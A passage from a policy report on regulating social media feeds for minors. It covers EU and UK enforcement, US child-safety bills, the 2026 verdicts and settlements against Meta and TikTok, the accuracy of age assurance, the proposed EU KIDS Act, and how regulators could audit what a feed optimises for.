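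On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, about what the For You feed selects. TikTok could answer much of the February finding by adding breaks and switching off autoplay, but a feed with breaks can still show a depressed child one sad video after another. The Commission now objects to this repetition. Dittmer reports that the Commission was particularly concerned about young users and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health. The finding closely resembles Amnesty's results. It also shows an advantage of a general duty, since most of the videos would break no rule individually.

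TikTok replied that the Commission had misrepresented how its platform works, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. That control helps teenagers who want fewer sad videos and know how to use it, but does little for those who ask for more of them, as the Molly Rose Foundation's researchers did.

All three findings are still provisional, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach the latest one.

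| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| Meta, Facebook and Instagram | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | Almost 2 years 2 months |
| TikTok, repeated harmful content | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | Over 2 years 8 months |

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, almost 17 months after its preliminary findings in the case. It fined X €120 million over matters such as misleading verification badges, which were easier to establish than addictive design. At that pace, the case about TikTok's addictive design would end in July 2027, not counting any appeal, more than three years after the Commission opened it.

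### Britain's duty on recommendations

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific about the harm, naming kinds of content from which services must protect children, but it leaves companies some choice of method. Services must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in at-risk age groups from a second category of content, which includes bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts.

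Codes from the regulator, Ofcom, took effect on 25 July 2025 and explain what this means for feeds. If a service carries enough risk of such content, its recommender system should keep anything likely to fall into the first category out of children's feeds. Material in the second category and some content about depression and body image should appear less prominently. The word "likely" means a company should act on its software's estimate without waiting for a moderator to confirm it.

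Suppose 30 of the 300 videos that a feed would show a girl in a day encourage self-harm, and the software recognises and hides 95% of them. She would then see one or two, which is a large improvement, but the software would do nothing about sad videos that fit no category. If the company sets it to catch more, it will also hide more videos in which people describe how they recovered.

Companies that follow the codes count as complying with the duty, and those that use another method must be able to justify it. This gives companies more certainty than the EU's guidelines do, but little reason to go beyond Ofcom's list. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

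Ofcom's early fines were for breaches that are easier to prove than harmful recommendations. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and that December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornographic websites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. An investigator can find a missing age check by visiting a website, but needs test accounts or the company's own data to show that a feed recommends self-harm videos to children. Even then, the company can reply that its software caught most of those videos.

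The Molly Rose Foundation tested Instagram and TikTok in May and June 2025, shortly before the codes took effect. Its results therefore describe the problem the codes were meant to solve. Repeating the test would be one of the simplest ways to find out whether the codes solved it.

### A duty of care in the US Congress

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in 2022, would create a similar duty in federal law. The Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care in how they create and use design features, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to compulsive use.

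The duty covers a harm only if a reasonable person would agree that the company could have foreseen it and that the design feature contributed to it. It does not require a company to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something, so it applies more to what a feed promotes than to what a platform hosts. The bill would separately let minors opt out of personalised recommendations.

The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. That December, House Republicans proposed their own version, which replaced the duty of care with a requirement for reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs but not depression or compulsive use. The KIDS Act, a package of child safety bills that the House took up in 2026, builds on this narrower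 approach.

The two versions would affect recommender systems very differently. A feed that fills up with sad videos could breach the Senate's duty, but the House's list of harms would hardly apply to it. The House version would also override state laws on the subjects it covers. Depending on how courts read that clause, Congress could weaken California's and New York's rules on feeds without replacing them with a strong duty. Neither bill has become law. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) blames inaction in Congress for the states' scattered attempts to protect children through their own laws and lawsuits.

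### The verdicts of 2026

A plaintiff who sues a platform for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. Her lawyers usually challenge the app's design rather than the posts on it, because Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish.

The first such case to reach a verdict involved a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube since she was 6 and Instagram since she was 9. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her family life. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

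The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to one woman. Jurors could consider her history in detail, which studies of averages leave out, but they could not observe how she would have fared with a different feed. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about feeds in general. It mattered to the companies because it showed that jurors were willing to treat an app's design as a cause of someone's illness.

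A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was largely about whether Meta had misled the public about safety on its apps, including the danger of sexual exploitation, so it is less relevant to ranking. In August a court ordered Meta to provide another $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people, bringing the total to $942 million. A separate $25 billion judgment for New Mexico concerns data privacy.

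Neither jury told Meta how to rank posts. Damages are supposed to influence a company's design indirectly, by making harm expensive. The $6 million awarded to K.G.M. is too little to influence a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar cases are pending, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the companies would owe $18 billion.

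Companies can limit this pressure by settling before a jury decides. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first case brought by a school district in May 2026, although they had chosen it to be tried first, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The next school district trial is due in January 2027. Each settlement compensates a plaintiff but leaves the public and other companies without a ruling on which designs are negligent.

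### What the settlements change in the feed

The largest case was also the most likely to change how feeds work, because the states suing could seek design changes as well as money. In August 2026 the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, alleging that it had built features that drive compulsive use by young people. According to Fortune (2026), the states thought penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, less than ten days into the trial.

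Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay a guaranteed $12.1 billion over ten years and up to $5 billion more if its main rivals accept comparable terms, according to TechSpot. The guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court entered the judgment on the day of the announcement, but Fortune reported two days later that the judge still had to approve the agreement.

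Texas made its own $1 billion deal with Meta, which also includes a promise of more safety features, according to News From The States. Florida is still suing and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama, just before the case was due to go to trial. Many of the terms resemble Meta's.

| | Meta and 47 states | TikTok and Alabama |
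|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | Stays on, but teenagers may switch to a chronological one | Stays on, but teenagers may choose one without personalisation |
| Daily limit | 2 hours by default, which only a parent can change | 2 hours |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | No use from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Pauses | Prompts to take a "productive pause" | The same, after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use |
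| Guaranteed payment | $12.1 billion | $116.2 million |
| Further payment if others settle | Up to $5 billion | $183.8 million |

The sources for these terms are *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026), *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026), and Keller. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's, though some of the language is identical.

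The settlements mostly change when and how long teenagers can use the apps, and do far less to change how posts are ranked. Both companies may keep maximising engagement in teenagers' default feed, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement does not deal with infinite scroll. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, welcomed the option to turn off the algorithm, which he said young people had demanded for years.

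How much this option achieves will depend on how many teenagers use it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised Meta's settlement for leaving attention-maximising feeds as the default. It cited internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of young users had adopted some safety tools and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. Switching feeds may prove more popular than those tools, but if uptake were similarly low, almost all teenagers would have the same ranking as before.

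The time limits should have more effect because they apply by default, but two hours is still generous. Teenagers in TikTok's internal test of its 60-minute prompt used the app for about 108 minutes a day on average, so a 120-minute limit would mainly affect those who used it more than average, who are arguably the right people to reach. The night-time block may help more because it applies to everyone and protects sleep.

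An auditor approved by both sides will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on platform safety, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would not learn whether the changes had worked.

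Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants companies to meet "effectiveness obligations", with someone other than the companies measuring the harm that young people experience. This would bring the settlement closer to a duty to prevent harm. Currently, Meta could comply by making every listed change, even if teenagers were no better off.

### Paying states to bind competitors

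Under the most unusual terms, Meta will tighten its own time limits and pay the states more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions through a settlement, a law or verified voluntary action. Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Under TikTok's deal, which goes further, Alabama will receive 61% of its possible $300 million only if enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok.

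There is a reasonable argument for coordination among companies. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said teenagers move easily between dozens of apps. If only Instagram closes at midnight, some of them will open TikTok instead, and Meta will lose users without improving those teenagers' sleep. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, thinks the agreement could come close to a national standard if the other companies join.

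But the payments also give the states an interest in settling quickly, whatever the terms. Once Alabama has accepted TikTok's terms, it gains if other states settle, but not if they win something better at trial. According to an analysis for AEI, a think tank, the contingency provision gives Google and TikTok an incentive to pay about $5.3 billion and avoid being sued. Such settlements would make the industry's rules more uniform, but on terms that Meta negotiated first.

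One clause in Meta's settlement could weaken it. If a state gives a competitor more favourable terms for comparable claims, the state must adjust its agreement with Meta to match. Alabama has signed deals with both Meta and TikTok, so Meta may be able to claim any of TikTok's easier terms there if the clause covers product changes as well as money. Under another clause, any stricter terms that Meta accepts from one state will apply in all the others within 30 days.

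Even people who want stronger protection disagree about Meta's settlement. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media said the settlement was imperfect but included many of the protections her organisation had sought, such as safety by default and meaningful time limits. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against technology companies, objected that the settlement relies on parents instead of changing default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms.

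Keller's deeper objection is that state officials and companies negotiated these rules in private, and the teenagers subject to them had no chance to challenge them. She also argues that settlements let states obtain measures that courts might strike down as unconstitutional if a legislature required them. A company that settles has little reason to raise the constitutional objection on its users' behalf.

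Many people compared Meta's payment with the 1998 agreement in which cigarette companies promised American states more than $200 billion. Shahid, who also works for Tech Justice Law, thinks the comparison is misleading. The tobacco agreement restricted advertising for a product that stayed largely the same, whereas Meta's product keeps changing in response to data about each user. On this view, a list of terms written in 2026 could soon be out of date, a problem a general duty is meant to avoid.

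TikTok reached a federal settlement in the same month as Meta's, but it concerned data rather than design. The company agreed to pay $400 million over alleged breaches of children's privacy law, $300 million of it immediately, according to the Justice Department (2026).

### Flexible duties and their costs

The best argument for a general duty is that it is hard to evade. A company can satisfy a rule requiring screen-time reminders with a reminder that everyone dismisses, and TikTok's prompt came close to that. Because Article 35 of the DSA requires measures to be effective, the Commission could object to such tools even though TikTok had technically provided them. A general duty also doesn't require legislators to predict the next feature. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, and its duties will cover a feed assembled by a chatbot in 2027 just as well as they cover autoplay.

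A general duty also leaves the choice of method to the people who know the system best. TikTok's engineers are more likely than legislators to work out how to stop a feed from filling with sad videos. They might limit repetition, give less weight to rewatching or mix in other subjects, and they can test which works best. If legislators prescribed one of these methods, they might choose the wrong one.

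The drawback of a general duty is that nobody knows in advance how much a company must do to comply. Suppose TikTok reduces the share of sad videos in a vulnerable child's feed from 50% to 20%. The Commission might consider this effective or might want 5%, and the DSA gives no figure. A cautious company could respond by removing everything about depression, including videos that help people. A bolder one could do little until the Commission objects, and would earn more than the cautious company over three years of proceedings.

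Private lawsuits have the same defect, and it is worse there because one jury may find a design negligent and the next may not. Most cases settle without deciding the question. PPC Land notes that Meta's agreement expressly sets no standard of care and creates no precedent in states that did not join it. The litigation therefore gives a smaller company little guidance on how to design a lawful feed for 14-year-olds.

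Proof is easier under the DSA than in an American negligence case. The Commission has to show only that TikTok assessed its risks badly or did too little about them, not that it made a particular child ill. But the Commission must still prove this, and the company initially holds much of the evidence. Dittmer regards this burden of proof as the DSA's great weakness, because regulators have to prove non-compliance with standards that were never clear.

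Lawmakers can combine a general duty with specific rules. They could forbid a few practices, such as waking 13-year-olds with alerts about popular clips, and use the duty against harmful practices that companies develop later. The EU is moving this way with the proposed KIDS Act, which would add rules on named features to the DSA. Companies would then know their minimum obligations, and the slow procedure for enforcing the general duty would be needed only for new or disputed designs.

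### Making platforms prove safety

Dittmer proposes that EU regulators set binding standards for platform design and require companies to prove with specific evidence that they comply. Von der Leyen describes the KIDS Act as shifting the burden of proof to platforms in this way. The rules for medicines are similar, in that a manufacturer must test a drug before selling it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for feeds. Suppose a study compares 1,000 teenagers who have a platform's normal feed with 1,000 who have a plainer one. After three months, wellbeing is 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the normal feed, which is about the average effect found in studies of social media as a whole. The margin of error is about 0.09, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 worse to 0.04 better. With these results, a regulator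 required to prove harm would fail, and so would a company required to prove that its feed lowers wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

A company therefore currently benefits from running small studies or none. If it had to prove safety, it would need a large study, because ruling out a harm of 0.05 takes about as many teenagers as detecting one, roughly 6,300 in each group.

An average could still hide severe harm to a few teenagers. To check for this, companies could ask teenagers about depression at the start and separately analyse those who report it. Ruling out a large harm to them, say 0.3 standard deviations, would take only about 175 such teenagers in each group. If one teenager in twenty is depressed, each group would need about 3,500 teenagers to include that many. A company that does this analysis could therefore test for serious harm to a vulnerable minority more easily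 than for slight harm to everyone.

The main objection is that nobody can prove a feed completely safe, so legislators would have to say how much harm is tolerable, over what period and compared with what. A chronological feed, perhaps the obvious comparison, has its own faults. In the 2020 experiment with Meta, it showed adults less reliable content. Strict testing would also favour the largest companies, since a new app with 5,000 teenage users cannot run a study with 6,300 in each group. If every change to a ranking formula needed approval, companies would delay improvements as well as harmful changes.

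These problems are reasons to limit the burden, which could apply only to the largest platforms and only to major features such as autoplay or a feed that maximises engagement. Companies would have to publish what they planned to measure before the test began, so that they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards. A company that failed to prove a feature safe would have to leave it off for minors, so that children would not be exposed to it while its safety was uncertain. The company would be fined only if the regulator proved a breach, so it would not be punished for the uncertainty itself.

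## Establishing which users are minors

A company that must switch off autoplay for a 14-year-old has to know that she is 14, or switch it off for everyone. Rules that protect only minors therefore depend on age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. Age assurance also affects adults, because a company cannot identify minors without checking adults' ages too.

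### Asking, guessing and checking

Under self-declaration, users type a birth date or tick a box. Better Internet for Kids, an EU information site, calls this quick but easy to cheat. The European Commission has begun to act against platforms with weak checks. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*. The Commission had opened an investigation into Snapchat over similar failings in March.

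A company can also infer age from behaviour, such as what a user watches and which accounts they follow. Snap, for example, estimates ages from behavioural information, according to a correction to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, the main report of a large Australian trial in 2025. Users don't have to do anything for this method to work, and may not notice it. It is bound to work badly on new accounts, which have no history to analyse.

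In facial age estimation, the user provides a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates how old the face looks. The software does not need to identify the user, but the user has to trust the company to delete the picture.

A passport or identity card gives an exact birth date. It also gives a name, and the company still has to check that the document belongs to the person presenting it.

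The EU's age verification app is supposed to provide the accuracy of a document without handing the document to the platform.

1. The user proves her age to a trusted provider with an electronic ID, a passport or an identity card, as SCL's *European Commission sets out approach for age verification* explains.
2. The provider issues a proof of age, which she keeps in the app.
3. When a platform needs to know whether she is over 15, the app sends "true" or "false" and nothing else about her.

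The Commission also recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. These should make it harder to track which sites a user visits. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that people found security flaws in the app soon after the Commission launched it in early April. A true-or-false answer also cannot show who is holding the phone, so a child might borrow an older sibling's.

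### Error rates near the age limit

The US standards institute, NIST, tests facial age estimation software that companies submit. NIST reported that in 2014 a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with the most accurate program. The software has improved a lot since, but it still cannot reliably distinguish people whose ages differ by a year. For children aged 13 to 16, the best program in one recent round was wrong by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

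Platforms can compensate by setting the pass mark well above the legal age. Regula, which sells such software, gives the example of a legal limit of 18 and a pass mark of 25. Anyone who looks younger than 25 must then pass a second check, such as a document check. NIST measures how many minors look old enough to skip that check. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest rate in one NIST report as 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that rates in the first round of these tests ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on the better set of photographs. Under a law that merely requires "age estimation", one company's product could therefore let through many times more minors than another's.

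The Australian trial examined more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presented the result as proof that age assurance is practical and achievable. According to Identity Week, however, the trial's report described errors as inevitable for users close to 16 and alternative checks as necessary. Particle News' *Australia's age assurance trial finds tech viable* reports that, in preliminary results, face scanning was accurate to within 18 months for 85% of people.

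John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released* says that the evidence contradicted some of the organisers' earlier claims. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Platforms can run these checks and can usually tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but a law with a limit of 16 requires them to recognise that a 15-year-old is under 16.

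### A million users

Suppose a platform has a million users, 25,000 of each age from 13 to 52, and must tell minors from adults by their faces. Its software's age estimates are off by two years on average, which is close to the best result for 13- to 16-year-olds. The errors follow a bell curve, with overestimates as common as underestimates.

| | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
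| 17-year-olds who pass as adults, out of 25,000 | about 10,500 | about 425 |
| Adults who fail, out of 875,000 | about 24,900 | about 175,000 |

The figure of 425 is based on the 1.7% rate NIST measured. Using the bell curve instead would give only about 36, which suggests that real software makes large mistakes more often than under a bell curve. Given NIST's margin of error, the true number could be from 175 to 675.

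Raising the pass mark to 25 cuts the number of misclassified 17-year-olds by 96%, but it sends a fifth of all adults to a second check. If one in five of those adults has no suitable document or refuses to show one, the company will treat 35,000 adults as minors. That may be acceptable if they only have the nuisance of losing autoplay, but losing an account could cut them off from friends or customers.

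A limit of 15 is harder to enforce this way. With a pass mark of 15, about 42% of 14-year-olds would pass, the same share as 17-year-olds when the pass mark is 18. A seven-year margin would send almost everyone aged 15 to 20 to a second check, and the youngest of them are the least likely to have a document proving their age.

### The age tiers in the EU KIDS Act

The Commission's proposal sets several age limits for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms.

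| Age | Account | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None | From the age of 3, a child may use a video service made for under-13s through a guardian's account |
| 13 and 14 | Only one that a guardian sets up | At most an hour a day, and the guardian approves contacts and can limit their number |
| 15 to 17 | Her own | The protections for minors stay on |
| 18 and over | Her own | The protections end once the company has established her age |

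The age limit of 15 applies only to services that pose a risk to younger children, but Article 6 defines risk broadly. A service qualifies if it has any one of the five features Rijo lists: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from beyond a user's existing connections, and features that encourage uninterrupted or repeated use. Dreyer observes that every large platform has at least one of these, and that small companies get no exemption. In principle, a company could admit younger children by removing all five. A messaging-style network for classmates might manage this, but TikTok would lose most of its service.

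Companies would also have six months from the date the law applies to establish which existing account holders are under 15. They would then have to disable those accounts, along with any whose holder's age they could not establish. They would have to use an EU verification solution unless they were already highly confident that the holder was old enough. Dreyer says the Commission gives two examples of evidence for this, stored credit card details and the date the account was opened. An account opened in 2012 can hardly belong to a 14-year-old. But a 17-year-old who opened her account last year and cannot prove her age would lose it, even though the law entitles her to one.

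### Who has to prove what

Under many existing rules, a platform benefits from not knowing a user's age. Until the end of 2026, for example, a company subject to California's consent law can treat a 14-year-old as an adult as long as it doesn't know her age.

The KIDS Act would reverse this by protecting everyone the company has not established to be an adult. A company would have to establish that a user is at least 18 before giving her an endless feed ranked by watch time, so it would have a commercial reason to find out users' ages, and probably to press adults to verify theirs.

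Under the account limit, a platform must establish that each new user is at least 15, so every adult who wants a new account must go through an age check, as Meineck (2026) points out in *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*. A separate version for minors does not require this of every adult, because those who are content with that version can keep it without proving their age. Meineck's article describes a draft that leaked the day before the Commission presented the law. In that draft, accounts require verification based on evidence such as identity documents. A service that anyone can open without an account must either be suitable for children or check ages, and an estimate from a face scan may be enough for that check. Given the error rates of such estimates, it makes sense to require the stricter method for a limit as low as 15.

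### Profiling children to protect them

Inferring age from behaviour requires the kind of profiling that other rules are meant to keep out of minors' feeds. To conclude that a user is 14 without asking her, a company has to analyse a record of what she watches and when, and it could also use that record to keep her watching.

A company can legally use implicit signals to estimate a user's age without using them to recommend content. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would switch off recommendations based on these signals but would not stop companies from collecting them, and California's SB 976 lets companies use signals that show whether someone is a minor. But outsiders would find it hard to confirm that records kept for age checks never reached the ranking system. The software may also mistake an adult for a child, such as a mother who watches cartoons with her son.

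Legislators could reduce the problem by letting companies use only a short list of facts, such as the account's opening date, and requiring them to delete the rest of the analysis once they had established an age. Other methods create records too. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that some companies in the Australian trial were building tools that would let police or regulators retrace how people had verified their age, although nobody had required them to. The DSA Observatory's *The Commission’s approach to age assurance* argues that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors overstate how proportionate age checks are and neglect data protection.

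### The Data Protection Supervisor's objections

On 12 November 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, whose independent office advises the EU on privacy, published an opinion on the KIDS Act. He strongly supports EU-wide rules to protect young people online but wants fewer age checks and more safe features for everyone, according to Meineck (2026) in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*.

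His broadest objection is that the proposal covers games, app stores and chatbots as well as social media, so people would have to prove their age for services that matter in daily life. He asks legislators to work out which functions need an age check. He also warns that children can get round the checks with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and that a measure people routinely evade may provide only an appearance of safety.

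The practical objection is the hardest to dismiss. A parent who sets up an account for a 13-year-old would have to prove digitally that she is the child's guardian, and no system for doing this exists yet. Wiewiórowski wants the duties to begin only when the tools are available throughout the EU. Otherwise, companies would have to refuse families supervised accounts or use methods that require them to disclose more.

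He also points out that addictive design and recommender systems can harm adults, especially vulnerable ones, and that protecting only minors might unintentionally reduce protection for everyone else. The Digital Fairness Act partly addresses this, but it mostly offers adults a way to turn these features off.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission argues in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* that one age limit would replace diverging national rules and give all children in the EU similar protection. By April 2026, France was considering a ban for under-15s, Spain for under-16s and Germany for under-14s, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. Without a common rule, a platform might have to apply a different limit in each country, and children could evade the stricter limits by appearing to be in a neighbouring country.

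The Commission relies on the app to protect privacy. Euronews reports that von der Leyen compares it to shops asking for proof of age before selling alcohol. The app would disclose less than an identity card shown to a cashier. However, a platform would have to check a 50-year-old who wanted a new account, whereas a cashier seldom asks someone that age for proof.

The app also does not help people who cannot or will not use it. Christoph Schmon of the digital rights group EFF argues that the law would undermine the privacy of all users (Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*). According to LaCasse, the lobbying group CCIA Europe warns that data linking children to their guardians would attract criminals. That danger is greatest if each platform collects its own copies of documents, which is a good argument for finishing the app before the duties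 begin.

### Feed limits and bans on access

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require listed social media services to keep under-16s from having accounts, according to interface's *Social Media Age Gating in the EU*. The British government has announced a ban for under-16s. Indonesia has begun to enforce one, while Brazil lets under-16s keep accounts linked to a parent's.

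The best evidence so far comes from Australia and is discouraging. LaCasse reports that in August 2026 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, identified relatively easy ways teenagers were still getting onto social media. The number of accounts that platforms close is a poor measure of a law like Australia's, because a child can open a new account with a false age or watch without an account. The share of under-16s who still use the apps would be more informative, especially alongside a record of which version of the feed they receive.

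Children who evade a ban usually pretend to be older, so they may get the adult feed with no protection. As an invented example, suppose 100 children aged 14 use an app. Under a ban, 60 leave and 40 pose as adults. Under a rule that only limits their feeds, 90 accept the plainer version and 10 pose as adults, because they have less to gain by lying. If the plainer feed is nearly harmless, the limit is better, because it leaves 10 children on the adult feed instead of 40. If social media harms 14-year-olds however it ranks posts, the ban is better, because 60 of them stop using the app.

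Haidt's argument for collective action supports a ban, since a girl loses less by leaving Instagram if her friends leave too. But this benefit depends on compliance. If 40 out of every 100 stay, those who obey the law may still be left out of conversations among much of their class.

Mistakes about a user's age do more harm under a ban on accounts than under a rule on feeds. If software judged a 16-year-old to be 15, she would lose her account in Australia, while under a rule on feeds she would lose only some recommendations.

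### Keeping children off or changing the product

Supporters of age limits doubt that platforms will make their products safe enough. The European think tank interface reports that ministers from 13 EU countries signed an article calling the existing legal framework insufficient and demanding immediate action. An age limit does not require regulators to understand a ranking formula, and it protects children from harms that nobody has yet traced to a particular feature.

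Opponents reply that a ban removes what children value along with what harms them, and gives companies no reason to improve the product for those who remain. The research network EU Kids Online called its 2025 statement on the subject *Protecting, not excluding*. Interface thinks the main problem is weak enforcement of existing EU laws. According to MLex's *EU experts' child-access report criticized over age-verification risks* (2026), the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe also wants the EU to enforce the DSA before writing new rules, and warns that even an age limit of 13 could require large-scale age checks. The slow pace of the Commission's DSA cases against TikTok and Meta makes the argument for relying on existing law less persuasive.

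Some proposals combine the two approaches. In July 2026 an expert panel backed by von der Leyen recommended restrictions for under-13s and extensive rules on safe design, according to *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026). The KIDS Act does the same with higher ages. In a legal study of minimum ages, Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026) consider the existing EU rules already quite protective and suggest a smaller change, which would make it easier for the Commission to prove a breach when it enforces an age limit.

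Platforms could also apply Wiewiórowski's advice to tie age checks to specific functions by giving everyone the version designed for minors and checking the age only of people who ask for autoplay or a feed ranked by engagement. Most of the KIDS Act's design rules could work this way if legislators dropped the account limit. Adults who never asked for these features would not have to prove their age, and a 12-year-old who lied about her birthday would still get the protected version. Supporters of a minimum age could fairly object that nobody has shown this version to be safe for a 12-year-old, and that platforms would have a strong incentive to make switching to the adult version easy and tempting.

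## Checking what a feed optimises for

Even when a company knows that a girl is 14, a regulator still has to find out whether her feed complies with the rules for minors. Anyone holding her phone can see whether autoplay is off, but it is much harder to tell whether the company still ranks videos to maximise her viewing time, because the ranking happens on its own servers and she sees only the result.

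### Why the objective is hard to see

A feed's objective is spread across several systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms as running many interconnected systems instead of one algorithm. A company could remove watch time from the scoring formula but keep it in the model that shortlists content, or in the A/B tests used to decide which version of the feed to keep.

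The order of the posts reveals little about the formula. In the three-video example, A, B and C appear in that order for any weight from 0 to 0.38 on the teenager's later verdict. An outsider could not work out even that range without the probabilities predicted for her, which only the company has. The weights also change so often that an investigator's answer may be out of date before publication.

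A company can also be sincere about its goal and still optimise for something else. Suppose its formula gives no weight to watch time, but its teams keep whichever changes raise viewing in tests. If they keep 20 changes that each raise viewing by 0.5%, teenagers will be watching about 10% more by the end of the year.

### Documents and experiment logs

A company's record of launches is therefore better evidence of its objective than the formula. A regulator could ask for every ranking test from the past year that included minors, with its effects on viewing time and survey ratings and the company's decision. The second and third rows of this invented log matter most.

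| Result of the test | Tests | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|
| More viewing, better ratings | 60 | 57 |
| More viewing, worse ratings | 30 | 24 |
| Less viewing, better ratings | 20 | 2 |
| Less viewing, worse ratings | 90 | 0 |

When viewing time and ratings conflicted, this company launched 80% of the changes that raised viewing time and 10% of those that raised ratings, so it was optimising for viewing time regardless of what it had told the public.

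Outsiders have mostly obtained internal records of what a feed optimises for through leaks or mistakes, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Kentucky's badly redacted complaint against TikTok. The European Commission can use its legal powers under the DSA instead. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems when the Commission asks, and Article 72 lets it order access to their databases and algorithms.

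Logs have gaps too. The company chooses which changes to test, so the log will not include improvements that nobody tried. The company also writes the survey. Employees who expect a regulator to read their memos will write fewer frank ones, which is a good reason to require a fixed record of every test instead of relying on what staff write.

### What X's published code leaves out

X has gone further than other large platforms in publishing its code, but its releases show how much a company can still leave out. X apparently published the January 2026 code without the weights, then added them in August. Reproducing a particular user's feed would still require the trained models and the record of that user's behaviour, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

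An inspector with access to X's servers could check whether the published code matches the live system by running a sample of real sessions through the code and comparing the results with the posts users saw. This would not show why the company chose the weights in the code, because that depends on X's tests.

Publishing a feed's ranking code is most useful for catching contradictions. If a company says it puts users' stated preferences first but its code gives them a tiny weight, anyone can point this out, although the weight alone does not show how much a signal matters.

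### How many test accounts are enough

Charities and journalists use test accounts because these require no cooperation from the company. The accounts show what a feed recommends under known conditions, but a handful of them can prove only large differences.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether 15-year-olds who linger on sad videos receive more harmful ones than 15-year-olds who don't, and the true shares are 8% and 5%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of videos she needs from each group is

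n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

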